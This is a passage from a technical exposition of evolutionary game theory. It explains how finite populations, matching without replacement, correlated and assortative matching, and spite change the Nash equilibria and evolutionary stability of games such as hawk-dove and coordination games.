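The same argument limits the error in an expected payoff calculated from the population shares, as if players were drawn with replacement. The error is at most D × k(k − 1)/(2N), where k is the number of players in a match, including the one receiving the payoff, and D is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs that player's strategy can earn. Hawk's payoffs range from −1 to 2, so D is 3, and in a population of 100 the error is at most 0.03. In the table above, it is 0.015.

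The bound grows roughly with the square of the number of players. Keeping the error below 1 per cent of D requires a population of 100 for a two-player game and 4,500 for a ten-player game. If one strategy's expected payoff exceeds another's by more than the sum of their two errors, it is also higher when the players come from the actual finite pool. But at a mixed equilibrium the strategies have equal expected payoffs, so even a tiny error can make one better than another, and the bound cannot rule this out at any population size.

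The repeat bound is nearly exact when every person in the pool differs in a relevant way. For that case, Gavalakis and colleagues report David Freedman's result that the largest difference lies between 1 − e^(−k(k−1)/(2N)) and k(k − 1)/(2N). For three draws from 100, these limits are 0.0296 and 0.03. The bound is much too high when many people share a few strategies, because drawing the same A-player twice is then little different from drawing two A-players. Persi Diaconis and Freedman proved that with c strategies the difference is at most ck/N. For 100 draws from a population of 1,000 with two strategies, that gives 0.2, while the repeat bound gives 4.95, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

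The difference is smaller still when the population is split evenly between two strategies. *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) quotes another result by Diaconis and Freedman, that the difference is then proportional to the fraction of the population drawn. It is about 0.24 times that fraction, or 0.024 for 100 draws from 1,000.

### Matching infinitely many people

Many models avoid these corrections by assuming an infinite population, in which leaving out one person changes nothing. The assumption is also meant to remove chance variation from the matching. If 100 people, half of them Hawks, pair off at random, an average of 25.3 of the 50 pairs contain a Hawk and a Dove, with a standard deviation of about 3.6, or 7 per cent of all pairs. With 10,000 people, the standard deviation is 0.7 per cent of all pairs. In an infinite population, modellers want exactly half the pairs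 to be mixed in every round.

Biologists relied on this idea long before anyone proved it. In 1908, G. H. Hardy and Wilhelm Weinberg independently used it to work out how random mating combines the variants of a gene. If 60 per cent of reproductive cells carry one variant, then 36 per cent of offspring receive it from both parents and 48 per cent from just one. Duffie and Sun (2004), in *The Exact Law of Large Numbers for Independent Random Matching*, list large bodies of economic research that made the same assumption without a mathematical foundation.

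Random matching is hard to formalize because matches in a finite population cannot be fully independent: if Ann meets Bob, then Bob meets Ann. This dependence disappears with a continuum of people, say one for every number between 0 and 1. But if each of them tosses a coin independently, the people who get heads may be scattered so irregularly that their set has no length, so the share of the population who get heads is undefined. Duffie and Sun point out that in the usual mathematical framework, a continuum of independent random variables has this kind of problem unless almost all of the variables are constants.

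Boylan (1992), in *Laws of Large Numbers for Dynamical Systems with Randomly Matched Individuals*, used a countable population, with one person for every whole number. He showed that some matching scheme makes the random system behave exactly like its deterministic approximation, and that the approximation is good for a large finite population over finitely many periods. Gilboa and Matsui, in *A Model of Random Matching*, also used countable populations, but made every individual equally likely to be drawn. Each individual must then have probability zero, so the individual probabilities don't sum to the whole population's probability of one. Gilboa and Matsui kept enough structure for a law of large numbers to hold, but Duffie and Sun object that many standard tools of probability fail in such a setting.

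In 1999, Alós-Ferrer returned to modeling the population as a continuum. According to Duffie and Sun, he cut the interval of people into pieces and rearranged them so that people met in the right proportions. They object that the matches are not independent and note that he warned against using the construction to justify informal appeals to a law of large numbers.

Duffie and Sun's own solution required less independence and used a larger mathematical framework. For almost any two people, their partners' strategies must be independent of each other. The framework also guarantees that averaging over people and then over chance gives the same answer as averaging in the opposite order. Duffie and Sun proved that the proportion of the population who use strategy k and meet a user of strategy l is then exactly x_k × x_l, with probability one.

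In a companion paper, *Existence of Independent Random Matching* (2007), Duffie and Sun proved that such a matching exists. Their proof uses nonstandard analysis, which treats infinitely large and infinitely small numbers rigorously. An infinitely large population pairs off much as a finite one would, and the remaining dependence between matches is so small that it rounds to zero. *Independent Random Matching with Many Types* (Podczeck and Puzzello, 2010) provides foundations that use only standard measure theory and allow infinitely many types.

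An analyst studying 500 people can use the distribution each person faces. The infinite model is a convenience, and its long-run predictions need care. Miękisz, in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, compares two models of a coordination game in which one strategy has the higher payoff if everyone uses it, while the other is safer against an evenly split population. In both models, people occasionally switch strategy at random. If everyone earns their average payoff against all possible opponents, the safe strategy prevails in the long run as random switches become rare. If each person meets only one opponent per period, two people who try the higher-payoff strategy may happen to meet and do well, and that strategy prevails in a large enough population. But Miękisz also shows that if people revise one at a time and the rate of random switching is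 low but fixed, a sufficiently large population mostly plays the safe strategy even when each person meets only one opponent per period.

One person can still influence a large population if everyone watches individuals closely. *Meanfield approximation of forward-looking population dynamics* (Iijima and Oyama, 2025) describes a public-goods game in which newcomers see exactly what everyone is doing and contribute only if everyone else does. A single free-rider then causes later arrivals to stop contributing. If contributing reduces a player's payoff by a small enough amount, this threat sustains universal contribution in every sufficiently large population, even though free-riding always gives a higher immediate payoff. When newcomers see only a suitably noisy signal of the population state, each person's influence becomes negligible as the population grows.

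### When matching is not random

Even an infinite population can be stable away from a Nash equilibrium if some people play more often than others. Duffie and Sun allow the chance of finding a match to depend on a person's type. Suppose Hawks always find an opponent but Doves do so only half the time. If one third of the population are Hawks, equal numbers of Hawks and Doves play, and both earn 0.5 per match. If people judge strategies by their payoff per match, this population is stable, although the equilibrium share of Hawks is one half. The analyst should use the shares among people who play.

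Under assortative matching, people meet others who use their own strategy more often than chance would predict. Hauert and Miękisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, discuss its effects in a donation game, where each player can give up some payoff to provide the other with a larger benefit. Suppose a helper gives up 1 and the other player gains 3. Not helping saves 1 whatever the other player does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to help. Suppose also that each person meets a user of their own strategy with probability one half, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. When nearly everyone helps, a helper gets 2, while a rare non-helper meets another non-helper about half the time and averages 1.5. Universal helping is therefore stable against a few non-helpers, although it is not a Nash equilibrium of the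 donation game.

Whether an individual would gain by switching depends on why helpers meet each other. If people choose partners by their behaviour, someone who stops helping also loses helpful partners. The population is then at an equilibrium of a larger game that includes choosing partners. If helpers meet because they are relatives or neighbours, someone who stops helping keeps the same partners and gets 3 instead of 2. Helping can still survive natural selection, because relatives tend to inherit the same behaviour, but it would not survive if individuals could work out their own best replies.

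Hauert and Miękisz also consider people who compare payoffs with someone they have just played against. Suppose each person plays k matches, one against the person they will compare themselves with and the others against random opponents. With this report's hawk-dove payoffs, the stable share of Hawks is, by their formula, 1/2 + 1/(k − 1), provided k is greater than 3. With five matches, it is 75 per cent. Hawk looks better than it is because a Hawk who compares payoffs with a Dove has just taken the resource from that Dove. As the number of matches grows, the stable share falls toward one half.

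Opponents' choices can also be linked when people meet entirely at random, if they respond to a shared signal. Suppose everyone in the coordination game plays A on dry days and B on wet days, and 70 per cent of days are dry. Everyone always matches and earns 1, so nobody gains by ignoring the weather. Averaged over the year, A's share is 70 per cent, which is not an equilibrium of the original game. An analyst who multiplied the yearly shares would wrongly expect 42 per cent of pairs to mismatch, with A earning 0.7 and B 0.3.

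Robert Aumann called this arrangement a correlated equilibrium. Each person's choice is a best reply given their signal and what it implies about the others' choices. In the weather example, the population is at a Nash equilibrium each day, so an analyst who sorted the records by weather would find nothing unusual. Private signals can produce patterns that no such sorting would explain. Suppose a mediator in hawk-dove picks Hawk–Dove, Dove–Hawk or Dove–Dove with equal probability and tells each player only their own part. A player told to play Hawk knows that the opponent will play Dove, and earns 2 by obeying and 1 by disobeying. A player told to play Dove is equally likely to face Hawk or Dove, and earns 0.5 on average either way. Nobody gains by disobeying, yet two Doves meet in a third of matches and two Hawks never meet. No Nash equilibrium or mixture of Nash equilibria can produce this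 pattern.

Records of who met whom can reveal links like these. In the weather example, a year's records would show no mismatches instead of the 42 per cent that the product rule predicts. If a population of 100 that is half Hawks pairs off and only 12 of the 50 pairs are mixed, chance is an unlikely explanation, because random pairing produces 25.3 mixed pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 3.6. The analyst should then estimate the mix of opponents each strategy faces from the recorded matches instead of from the population shares.

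## Checking whether a sampled player gains by switching

When the members of a finite population meet one another at random, an analyst can check for an equilibrium by taking three steps for each strategy s that somebody uses:

1. Remove one user of s from the population and divide the remaining numbers by N − 1 to get the faced distribution.
2. Calculate the expected payoff of s against that distribution, and the expected payoff of every other strategy, including strategies that nobody uses.
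3. Compare the payoffs. If no alternative earns more than s, then s-users have no reason to switch. The population is at an equilibrium when this holds for every strategy in use.

For ten people who play hawk-dove, five of them Hawks, the calculation looks like this:

| Current strategy | The other nine people | Payoff from Hawk | Payoff from Dove | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 4 Hawks, 5 Doves | 6/9 | 5/9 | −1/9 |
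| Dove | 5 Hawks, 4 Doves | 3/9 | 4/9 | −1/9 |

Everyone would lose 1/9 per match by switching, so the population is at an equilibrium. It is easy to get this wrong by comparing the Hawks' earnings with the Doves'. Hawks earn 6/9 and Doves earn 4/9, which makes it look as if the Doves should switch. But a Dove who did so would be the sixth Hawk and would earn only 3/9. (People who copy high earners do compare earnings in this way, and it can lead them to a different state.)

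Suppose 100 people play the coordination game, half playing A and half playing B. An A-player's opponent is drawn from 49 A-players and 50 B-players, so an A-player earns 49/99 on average and would earn 50/99 by switching to B. A B-player would likewise gain 1/99 by switching to A. Since anyone would gain by switching alone, the even split is not an equilibrium of this population, although it is an equilibrium of the two-player game.

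### The size of the gain

A general formula explains why the two games differ. Let x be the population state, and let u(s,x) be the average payoff of s against the whole population. Against everyone except one s-user, s earns a total of Nu(s,x) − u(s,s), and an alternative s′ earns Nu(s′,x) − u(s′,s). Subtracting the first total from the second and dividing by the N − 1 possible opponents gives the gain from switching from s to s′:

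[N(u(s′,x) − u(s,x)) + u(s,s) − u(s′,s)]/(N − 1).

In a fully mixed equilibrium, where every strategy is in use, all strategies earn the same against x. The first part of the expression is then zero, and the gain is

(u(s,s) − u(s′,s))/(N − 1).

Only payoffs against s remain because the person missing from the pool of opponents is an s-user. A player who stays with s misses a match worth u(s,s), while one who switches to s′ misses a match worth u(s′,s). A Hawk is better off without the match against itself, which would give it −1, while a player who switched to Dove would have got 0 from that match. In the coordination game, an A-player misses a sure payoff of 1.

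The gain or loss from switching need not be the same for both strategies. Bernergård and Wärneryd use a version of the game called the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to go out together but prefer different places. Someone who insists on their own choice gets 2 if the other gives in, someone who gives in gets 1 if the other insists, and both get 0 otherwise. In the symmetric equilibrium, two thirds of people insist. In a population of 30, an insister loses 1/29 by switching and a person who gives in loses 2/29.

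None of this applies when each role has its own population, because sampled players are never among their own possible opponents. At a mixed equilibrium, a player then gains exactly zero by switching from one strategy in use to another, however small the populations are.

### Non-artifactual equilibria

Bernergård and Wärneryd built a definition on the fact that members of a finite population slightly under-meet their own strategy. A symmetric equilibrium in which everyone uses the mixture σ is non-artifactual if there is some positive number δ such that, for every ε between 0 and δ, every pure strategy s in use and every alternative s′,

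u(s,σ) − u(s′,σ) ≥ ε[u(s,s) − u(s′,s)].

The left side is the advantage of s against the full mixture. The right side is the correction for taking a small weight ε away from s. If ε is 1/N, the inequality is the three-step check for a population of N people, so the definition covers all sufficiently large populations at once. It also avoids the divisibility limits of finite populations, where a share of one third, for example, is possible only if N is a multiple of three.

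The main lemma replaces the condition on ε with a comparison of payoffs. An equilibrium is non-artifactual if and only if u(s′,s) ≥ u(s,s) for every s in use and every s′ that does equally well against σ. If s′ does worse than s against σ, the left side of the inequality containing ε is a fixed positive number, so the inequality holds when ε is small enough. If s′ does equally well, the left side is zero, and whether the inequality holds depends only on the sign of u(s,s) − u(s′,s), however small ε is. A larger population can therefore eliminate a gain from switching to a strategy that does worse against σ, but not a gain from switching to one that does equally well.

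In a fully mixed equilibrium, all pure strategies earn the same expected payoff, so the condition requires each one to be a worst reply to itself, possibly tied with others. Hawk and Dove both meet this condition. In the coordination game, A and B fail it because each is the best reply to itself.

The lemma also covers strategies that nobody uses. Alós-Ferrer gives a game in which A and B each earn 2 against the other and 0 against themselves, and a third strategy, C, earns −1 against A and 3 against B. When half the population plays A and half plays B, all three strategies earn 1 against the full mixture. In a population of ten, however, an A-player faces four A-players and five B-players, so A earns 10/9, B would earn 8/9 and C would earn 11/9. The A-player therefore gains by switching to C, and an analyst who compared only A and B would miss this.

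### The connection with neutral stability

With two strategies, the check for a single switcher agrees with a test against invading groups. Bernergård and Wärneryd proved that a fully mixed equilibrium of a symmetric two-strategy game is non-artifactual if and only if its mixture is neutrally stable. Suppose invaders play the first strategy, s₁, with a probability that differs from the equilibrium probability by d. Against other invaders, they earn more than an incumbent does by

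d²[u(s₁,s₁) − u(s₂,s₁) + u(s₂,s₂) − u(s₁,s₂)].

The mixture is neutrally stable exactly when the bracket is zero or negative. The bracket is also N − 1 times the sum of the two switching gains, from s₁ to s₂ and from s₂ to s₁. These gains always have the same sign at a mixed equilibrium, because if s₁ does better than s₂ against s₁, it must do worse against s₂ for the two to tie against a mixture of both. So the mixture is neutrally stable exactly when neither switch increases the player's payoff. The bracket is −2 in hawk-dove and 2 in the coordination game.

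Every symmetric two-strategy game has at least one non-artifactual equilibrium. If either strategy is a best reply to itself, the state in which everyone uses it is such an equilibrium. If neither strategy is a best reply to itself, each is the best reply to the other, and the mixed equilibrium is non-artifactual.

The agreement with neutral stability does not extend to pure equilibria. In the earlier game where two people do best if both choose S₁, everyone choosing S₂ is non-artifactual because a person who switches alone gains nothing, but S₂ is not neutrally stable.

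With three strategies, the two tests can disagree even about fully mixed equilibria. Bernergård and Wärneryd use rock-paper-scissors with 2 for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Playing each strategy a third of the time is neutrally stable because incumbents and invaders both average 1, whatever mixture the invaders play. But in a population of 30 with ten people playing each strategy, a Rock-player faces nine Rocks, ten Papers and ten Scissors. Rock earns 29/29, Paper would earn 28/29 and Scissors would earn 30/29. The Rock-player gains by switching to Scissors because Scissors loses only to Rock, and there is one fewer Rock-player to face.

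Even an ESS can fail the check. Alós-Ferrer raises the payoff for a win to 3, which makes the equal mixture an ESS, but a Rock-player still gains 1/29 by switching to Scissors. In rock-paper-scissors, the equal mixture can pass the check only if a draw is worth no more than a loss, because otherwise this switch is profitable.

Disagreement in the other direction is also possible, but Bernergård and Wärneryd's example of it contains an error. In their game, s₁ and s₂ each earn 6 against the other and 0 otherwise, and s₃ always earns 2. At equal thirds, all three earn 2. Invaders who split evenly between s₁ and s₂ average 3 against one another, while the incumbents average 8/3 against them, so the mixture is not neutrally stable. They say it is nevertheless non-artifactual because each pure strategy is a worst reply to itself. This is wrong for s₃, which earns 2 against itself, while s₁ and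 s₂ earn 0 against it. In a population of 30, an s₃-user gains 2/29 by switching. The example works if s₃ instead earns 6 against s₁ and 0 otherwise. Equal thirds is then still an equilibrium, and no player gains by switching. Invaders who play s₁ two fifths of the time and s₂ the rest earn 2.88 against one another, while the incumbents earn 2.8 against them, so the mixture is again not neutrally stable.

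A four-strategy game in Alós-Ferrer's paper makes the reason clearer. A and B earn 1 against each other, as do C and D. Every strategy earns 0 against itself, and matches between the two pairs earn each player less than 1, say 0.25. With ten people on each strategy, anyone who switches alone loses. But if one A-player switches to C anyway, every remaining A-player and every B-player would gain by switching to D, because there are now more C-players to meet. The check covers only one switch from the current state, whereas a test against a group of invaders also takes into account what happens after that switch.

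### Indifference and drift

In the two-population version of hawk-dove, nobody gains or loses by switching strategies at the mixed equilibrium. Alós-Ferrer sees this as a serious problem for the usual population interpretation, because an indifferent person has no reason to keep their current strategy and will eventually try the other one.

Suppose there are ten owners and ten intruders, with five Hawks in each population. An owner who drifts from Hawk to Dove loses nothing, but intruders now face four Hawks in ten, so they earn 0.8 from Hawk and 0.6 from Dove. If an intruder becomes a Hawk in response, owners earn strictly more from Dove, and the two populations start moving toward the convention in which intruders fight and owners yield. Unless someone happens to drift back early on, the first owner's switch has undone the equilibrium, even though it left that owner's payoff unchanged.

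The finite single population avoids this problem in hawk-dove. Alós-Ferrer models people who occasionally get an opportunity to revise their strategy. They use myopic best reply, which means they choose a best reply to what the others are currently doing, assuming that the others will not change. When several strategies are equally good, a person may choose any of them, so indifferent people drift. A state is absorbing if the population never leaves it. With five Hawks among ten people, each person strictly prefers their current strategy by 1/9, so nobody drifts and the state is absorbing.

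His general condition resembles the lemma about non-artifactual equilibria, but with a strict inequality. A mixed strategy is absorbing in every large enough population that can exactly match its shares if and only if it is an equilibrium strategy and each pure strategy in use does strictly worse against itself than any other strategy that ties with it against the mixture would do against it. In the game where every payoff is 1, every equilibrium is non-artifactual because no switch raises a player's payoff, but none is absorbing because players drift between tied strategies. The condition also implies that a fully mixed equilibrium is never absorbing if the game has a strict symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies, as the coordination game does.

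These results depend on whether people leave themselves out of the population when they calculate their payoffs. Oechssler (1994), in *An Evolutionary Interpretation of Mixed-Strategy Equilibria*, compares people who do with people who don't. He points out that someone who knows only the percentages, not the population's size, cannot make this adjustment. He also assumes that anyone already playing a best reply keeps playing it. In the coordination game, people who count themselves therefore stay at the even split, because they consider both strategies equally good, while people who leave themselves out abandon it.

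The difference also matters in rock-paper-scissors. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −0.5, Oechssler's results imply that a population whose members count themselves among their possible opponents eventually reaches equal thirds. If they exclude themselves, the population cannot settle there. In a population of nine, for example, a Rock-player would gain 0.5/8 by switching to Scissors. Alós-Ferrer rejects the assumption that indifferent people stay put. He accepts that changing one's mind may be costly, but thinks this makes drift rare rather than impossible.

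### When the shares do not fit the population

Eleven people cannot split evenly between Hawk and Dove, so whether a nearby state is stable depends on the share of Hawks at which each person is indifferent. In the usual hawk-dove game, a person prefers Hawk if fewer than half of the others are Hawks and Dove if more than half are. With five Hawks among eleven people, a Dove faces five Hawks and five Doves and is indifferent. With six Hawks, a Hawk faces five of each and is indifferent. If one person revises at a time, the population moves back and forth between five and six Hawks. If many can revise at once, all six Doves might become Hawks together, and Alós-Ferrer shows that such a population never settles.

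This tie is unusual. In the general game, let q be the equilibrium share of Hawks. A Hawk wants to stay if fewer than q(N − 1) of the others are Hawks, and a Dove wants to stay if more than q(N − 1) are. Both conditions hold when the total number of Hawks lies strictly between q(N − 1) and q(N − 1) + 1. That range contains exactly one whole number unless q(N − 1) is itself whole, so the population almost always has one absorbing state. If the equilibrium number of Hawks, qN, is whole, the absorbing state has exactly that many Hawks.

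Alós-Ferrer writes that otherwise the absorbing state is the one closest to the equilibrium share, but this is not always true. If an injury costs 10 instead of 4, the equilibrium share of Hawks falls to 20 per cent, or 1.4 people in a population of seven, and the closest whole number is one. But with one Hawk, a Dove faces one Hawk and five Doves, and would earn 6/6 by switching to Hawk and 5/6 by remaining a Dove. The absorbing state has two Hawks, or 29 per cent of the population. In a small population, then, an observed share can be some way from the textbook figure and still be an exact equilibrium.

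From any start, best-replying people eventually reach the absorbing state. If they revise one at a time, the expected time grows in proportion to the population. If they revise independently, so that many may switch at once, they can repeatedly overshoot, and Alós-Ferrer argues that the time then grows exponentially. When N is odd, the coordination game has no absorbing state in which both actions are played. With 50 A-players and 51 B-players, the B-players are indifferent, but each A-player faces 49 A-players and 51 B-players and gains 0.02 by switching.

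Carmona and Podczeck (2021), in *Strict pure strategy Nash equilibria in large finite-player games*, show that some populations have no exact equilibrium in pure strategies at any even size of four or more. Their example amounts to a population in which half are conformists, who prefer the option most others choose, and half are contrarians, who prefer the option fewer others choose. Two conformists cannot choose differently in equilibrium, because the one choosing option 1 would have to see more others choosing 1 than the one choosing option 0 does, but in fact sees fewer. So all conformists choose the same option, say 0. Each contrarian then sees a majority of the others choosing 0 and chooses 1. But then each conformist sees a majority of the others choosing 1 and wants to switch. In an infinite population, an even split leaves everyone indifferent and is an equilibrium.

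Best-replying populations that mix conformists and contrarians may fluctuate forever. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2023) studied them in *From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics*. People in their model differ in how common an option, such as a new vaccine, must be among the others before they change their minds about it. According to earlier results that they cite, populations of only conformists settle, while populations of only contrarians either settle or alternate between two states. For mixtures, they proved that the fluctuations almost surely vanish as the population grows. When they increased the population in one simulated mixture from 30 to 3,840, the gap between the highest and lowest shares choosing one option shrank until it disappeared.

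### Artifacts or approximate equilibria

Bernergård and Wärneryd call the even split in the coordination game an artifact of infinite populations, because no finite population has an equilibrium at that split. But the gain from switching strategies shrinks as the population grows, from 1/99 with 100 people to 1/9,999 with 10,000.

In an ε-equilibrium, or approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching. At any symmetric equilibrium of the two-player game whose shares correspond to whole numbers of players in a population of N, a player can gain at most D/(N − 1) by switching, where D is the most that a change of strategy can add to the payoff against a single opponent. Every such equilibrium is therefore an approximate equilibrium of the finite population, and the approximation improves as N grows. Nash also expected only an approximate equilibrium.

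Related theorems cover much more general games. Carmona (2004) proved in *Nash Equilibria of Games with a Continuum of Players* that a strategy profile is an equilibrium of an infinite game if and only if it corresponds to a sequence of finite games in which nearly everyone nearly optimizes, with the exceptions and the errors both shrinking to zero. *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (2026) proves a similar result for people whose circumstances change over time and who discount later payoffs. For any ε, a large enough population is at an ε-equilibrium whenever the share following each plan is within 1/N of the infinite-population share.

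A gain of 1/99 is also very hard to notice. A person would need to play about 20,000 matches with each strategy for the difference to be twice its standard error, and that number grows with the square of the population. The advantage is easier to see for someone who knows everyone's strategy and plays each of the other 99 people once, because they get 50 points from B and 49 from A. This one-point difference per round stays the same however large the population is, although it becomes a smaller share of the total.

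A small gain from switching doesn't always mean that the population is nearly in equilibrium in any useful sense. In Carmona and Podczeck's example, n people each choose a number between 0 and 1, and all receive the average. If everyone chooses 0, one person who switches to 1 gains only 1/n, so this is a 1/n-equilibrium. Yet choosing 1 is best for each person whatever the others do, and if everyone chose 1, they would all get 1 instead of 0.

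In the coordination game, the gain also grows as people switch. If k of the 50 A-players have already switched to B, the next one gains (2k + 1)/99, which is about 0.01 for the first person and 0.21 for the eleventh. In an evenly split hawk-dove population of 100, once k Doves have become Hawks, a Hawk gains (2k − 1)/99 by becoming a Dove. The initial gain or loss is about the same size in both games, but the coordination population moves away from the even split, while the hawk-dove population returns to it.

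Carmona and Podczeck defend infinite-population equilibria by proving that, in their model, each one is the limit of strict pure equilibria of finite games whose payoffs approach those of the infinite game. An equilibrium that is not strict can become strict after a slight change in payoffs, and a strict equilibrium remains an equilibrium when the population is large but finite. Actions in that model vary continuously, like a firm's output, and payoffs are smooth. Their companion paper, *Pure strategy Nash equilibria of large finite-player games*, obtains a similar result for games with finitely many actions.

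Small differences in taste can make an even split in the coordination game an exact, strict equilibrium. Suppose 50 of the 100 people get an extra 0.02 from playing A and the other 50 get an extra 0.02 from playing B. If they all follow their tastes, an A-player earns 0.515 and would earn 0.505 by switching to B. But if a single A-player switches by mistake, the others who like A earn 0.505 from A and would earn 0.515 from B, so they want to switch too.

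The result also depends on how one models a person's small influence. Barlo and Carmona (2006), in *Strategic Behavior in Non-Atomic Games*, model an infinite population where each person believes that they alone have a small influence on the overall pattern, then let that influence shrink to zero. Their test rules out everyone choosing 0 in a game where all receive the average, but it keeps the even split in the coordination game. In their version, each person faces an exactly even split among the others, and adding their own weight to either side doesn't change which side is better. Under random matching without replacement, A-players and B-players can't both face an even split, because an A-player does only if A-players outnumber B-players by one, and a B-player does only if B-players outnumber A-players by one.

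Barlo and Carmona also consider a separate population for each role, as Nash did, and in that case every Nash equilibrium passes their test. The charge that some equilibria are artifacts therefore applies only to populations whose members play each other. For these, Bernergård and Wärneryd are right that the even split in the coordination game is never an exact equilibrium when everyone has the same payoffs. With ten people, the gain from switching is 1/9, large enough to matter. With 10,000, few people would notice the gain. An analyst could reasonably call an even split in a population that large an approximate equilibrium, but should not expect the population to stay near that split once a few hundred people have switched the same way.

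## When success is measured against others in the same population

The no-gain test compares what a person earns with what the same person would earn after switching. Natural selection depends on a different comparison: a strategy spreads when its users leave more offspring than other members of the population do, whatever any of them would have left by behaving differently. The same is true of imitation when people copy whoever earns the most. In an infinite population the two comparisons agree, because one person's switch changes nobody else's payoff. In a finite population they can disagree, as they do when ten people play hawk-dove:

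| Hawks among ten people | Hawk's payoff | Dove's payoff | Who would gain by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9/9 | 5/9 | A Dove, by 1/9 |
| 5 | 6/9 | 4/9 | Nobody |
| 6 | 3/9 | 3/9 | A Hawk, by 1/9 |
| 7 | 0 | 2/9 | A Hawk, by 3/9 |

With five Hawks, a Dove who copies the top earners becomes the sixth Hawk and drops from 4/9 to 3/9. The other Doves also drop to 3/9, and the original Hawks drop from 6/9 to 3/9, so the copier earns less than before but no longer earns less than anyone else. At six Hawks, a Hawk would gain 1/9 by becoming a Dove, but imitators cannot learn this from the current Doves' payoffs, because those Doves each face six Hawks and a Hawk who switched would face only five.

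If n of N people are Hawks, a Hawk's total payoff against everyone else is 2(N − n) − (n − 1) and a Dove's is N − n − 1. The difference is N − 2n + 2, so payoffs are equal when n = N/2 + 1. That is a Hawk share of 1/2 + 1/N, or 60 per cent for ten people, 51 per cent for 100 and 50.1 per cent for 1,000. Alós-Ferrer shows that the equal-payoff point is exactly one Hawk above the equilibrium number in every version of hawk-dove in which an injury costs more than the resource is worth. In other two-strategy games with a stable mixture, the equal-payoff point shifts toward the strategy that does worse against itself, because nobody can be matched with themselves and each user of that strategy therefore avoids one bad match.

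In Alós-Ferrer's model, imitators choose at random when payoffs tie, so if one person revises at a time, the population of ten keeps moving between five, six and seven Hawks. If many can revise at once, all the Doves or all the Hawks will eventually happen to switch together. The population then stays uniform forever, because nobody is left using the other strategy to copy.

### Winning by harming others

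Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the ESS to finite populations. The simplest case has N − 1 people who use a strategy s and one mutant, an individual with a different strategy m. The mutant meets only s-users and earns u(m,s). An s-user meets the mutant in one match out of N − 1, and so earns on average

[(N − 2)u(s,s) + u(s,m)]/(N − 1).

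Schaffer's condition is that no mutant earns more than this. Rearranging it gives

u(s,s) − u(m,s) ≥ [u(s,s) − u(s,m)]/(N − 1).

The left side is what the mutant gives up by not playing s. The right side is the average harm it does to each of the others. A Nash equilibrium only requires the left side to be at least zero.

Suppose u(s,s) = 1, u(m,s) = 0.95 and u(s,m) = 0. Switching from s to m lowers a player's own payoff by 0.05, so everyone playing s is an equilibrium at any population size. But an s-user who meets a mutant gets 0 instead of 1. In a population of ten with one mutant, the s-users average 8/9, or about 0.89, while the mutant earns 0.95. The mutant earns more than the s-users when 1/(N − 1) is greater than 0.05, so when the population is smaller than 21. The payoffs are equal at 21, and the mutant earns less in larger populations.

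Biologists call it spite when an individual accepts a loss to impose a larger one on its competitors. Schaffer found that an ESS player in a finite population is spiteful, and that the spite increases as the population shrinks. *Evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium in finite populations* (Ania, 2005) restates the ESS condition as a Nash equilibrium of an altered game, in which each player maximizes the difference between their own payoff and the others'. In a population of two, s resists m if and only if s earns at least as much as m when they meet (u(s,m) ≥ u(m,s)).

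Spite can succeed even against a strategy that earns more against every opponent. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) gives an example in which A earns 3.1 against A and 1.02 against B, while B earns 3 against A and 1 against B. A earns more whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to play A. But when the two strategies meet, the B-player gets 3 and the A-player gets 1.02. In a population of 21 or fewer, B-players therefore earn more than A-players at every mixture of the two. In a population of 102 or more, A-players always earn more. At sizes in between, a single newcomer of either kind earns less than the residents.

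The same reasoning implies lower contributions to a shared good. *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* (Molina and Earn, 2021) considers random groups of n people drawn without replacement from a population of N. Each person bears the cost of their own contribution, and the whole group benefits from the total. At a Nash equilibrium with positive contributions, the marginal cost of contributing equals the contributor's marginal benefit. If success depends on doing better than others, the marginal cost must equal only (N − n)/(N − 1) of that benefit, because a contribution also raises the payoffs of competitors in the group. For groups of five from a population of 20, the fraction is 15/19, or 79 per cent. If the whole population forms one group, the fraction is zero, and whoever contributes least always earns the most.

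### The dispute over mixed strategies

Biologists came to this problem through mixed strategies. According to Neill's *Evolutionary stability for large populations* (2004), J. G. Riley in 1979 and W. L. Vickery in 1987 showed that a mutant can invade a finite population even if the population's common strategy meets Maynard Smith's definition of an ESS. Vickery's article was titled "How to cheat against a simple mixed strategy ESS".

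The hawk-dove game shows how such cheating works. Suppose everyone tosses a fair coin before each match to choose between Hawk and Dove, except for one mutant who always plays Hawk. The mutant earns 0.5 on average. Coin-tossers also average 0.5 against one another but −0.5 against the mutant, so in any finite population they earn less than 0.5 overall. Two Hawk mutants also do better than the coin-tossers, but three meet one another often enough to cancel their advantage, whatever the population size. A single mutant who always plays Dove does worse than the coin-tossers.

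Maynard Smith responded in 1988 with an article on whether a mixed strategy can be stable in a finite population. Taylor and colleagues report that he thought a mixed ESS, in which everyone randomizes, was more likely in hawk-dove than a genetic mixture of lifelong Hawks and Doves. Vickery replied later that year, in the same volume of the *Journal of Theoretical Biology* as Schaffer's paper.

Schaffer's answer to Maynard Smith's question is yes. Neill reports that Schaffer found the hawk-dove ESS plays Hawk more often in a finite population than in an infinite one, especially when the population is small. With the payoffs used here, Schaffer's condition gives a Hawk probability of 1/2 + 1/(N − 2) in a population of N people, where N is more than four. For ten people this is 62.5 per cent, compared with the 60 per cent at which lifelong Hawks and Doves earn the same. Against this mixture,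 a single mutant of any kind earns as much as everyone else, and two or more mutants of the same kind earn less. Schaffer also proved that a mixed ESS in any two-strategy game is stable against any one type of mutant, and he derived a separate condition for when two types can start to invade together.

Maynard Smith's claim about which kind of population is more likely has not held up as a general rule. Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Pure versus mixed strategists*, confirmed that natural selection can distinguish between individuals who randomize and a mixture of fixed types, including in finite-population hawk-dove. But Orzack and Hines (2005), in *The Evolution of Strategy Variation*, found that finite size has effects of the same order for and against a single common strategy, so neither predominates. In their simulations, populations generally reached a single common ESS much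 less often than earlier work had reported. How often they did depended on population size, the type of competition and the initial strategies.

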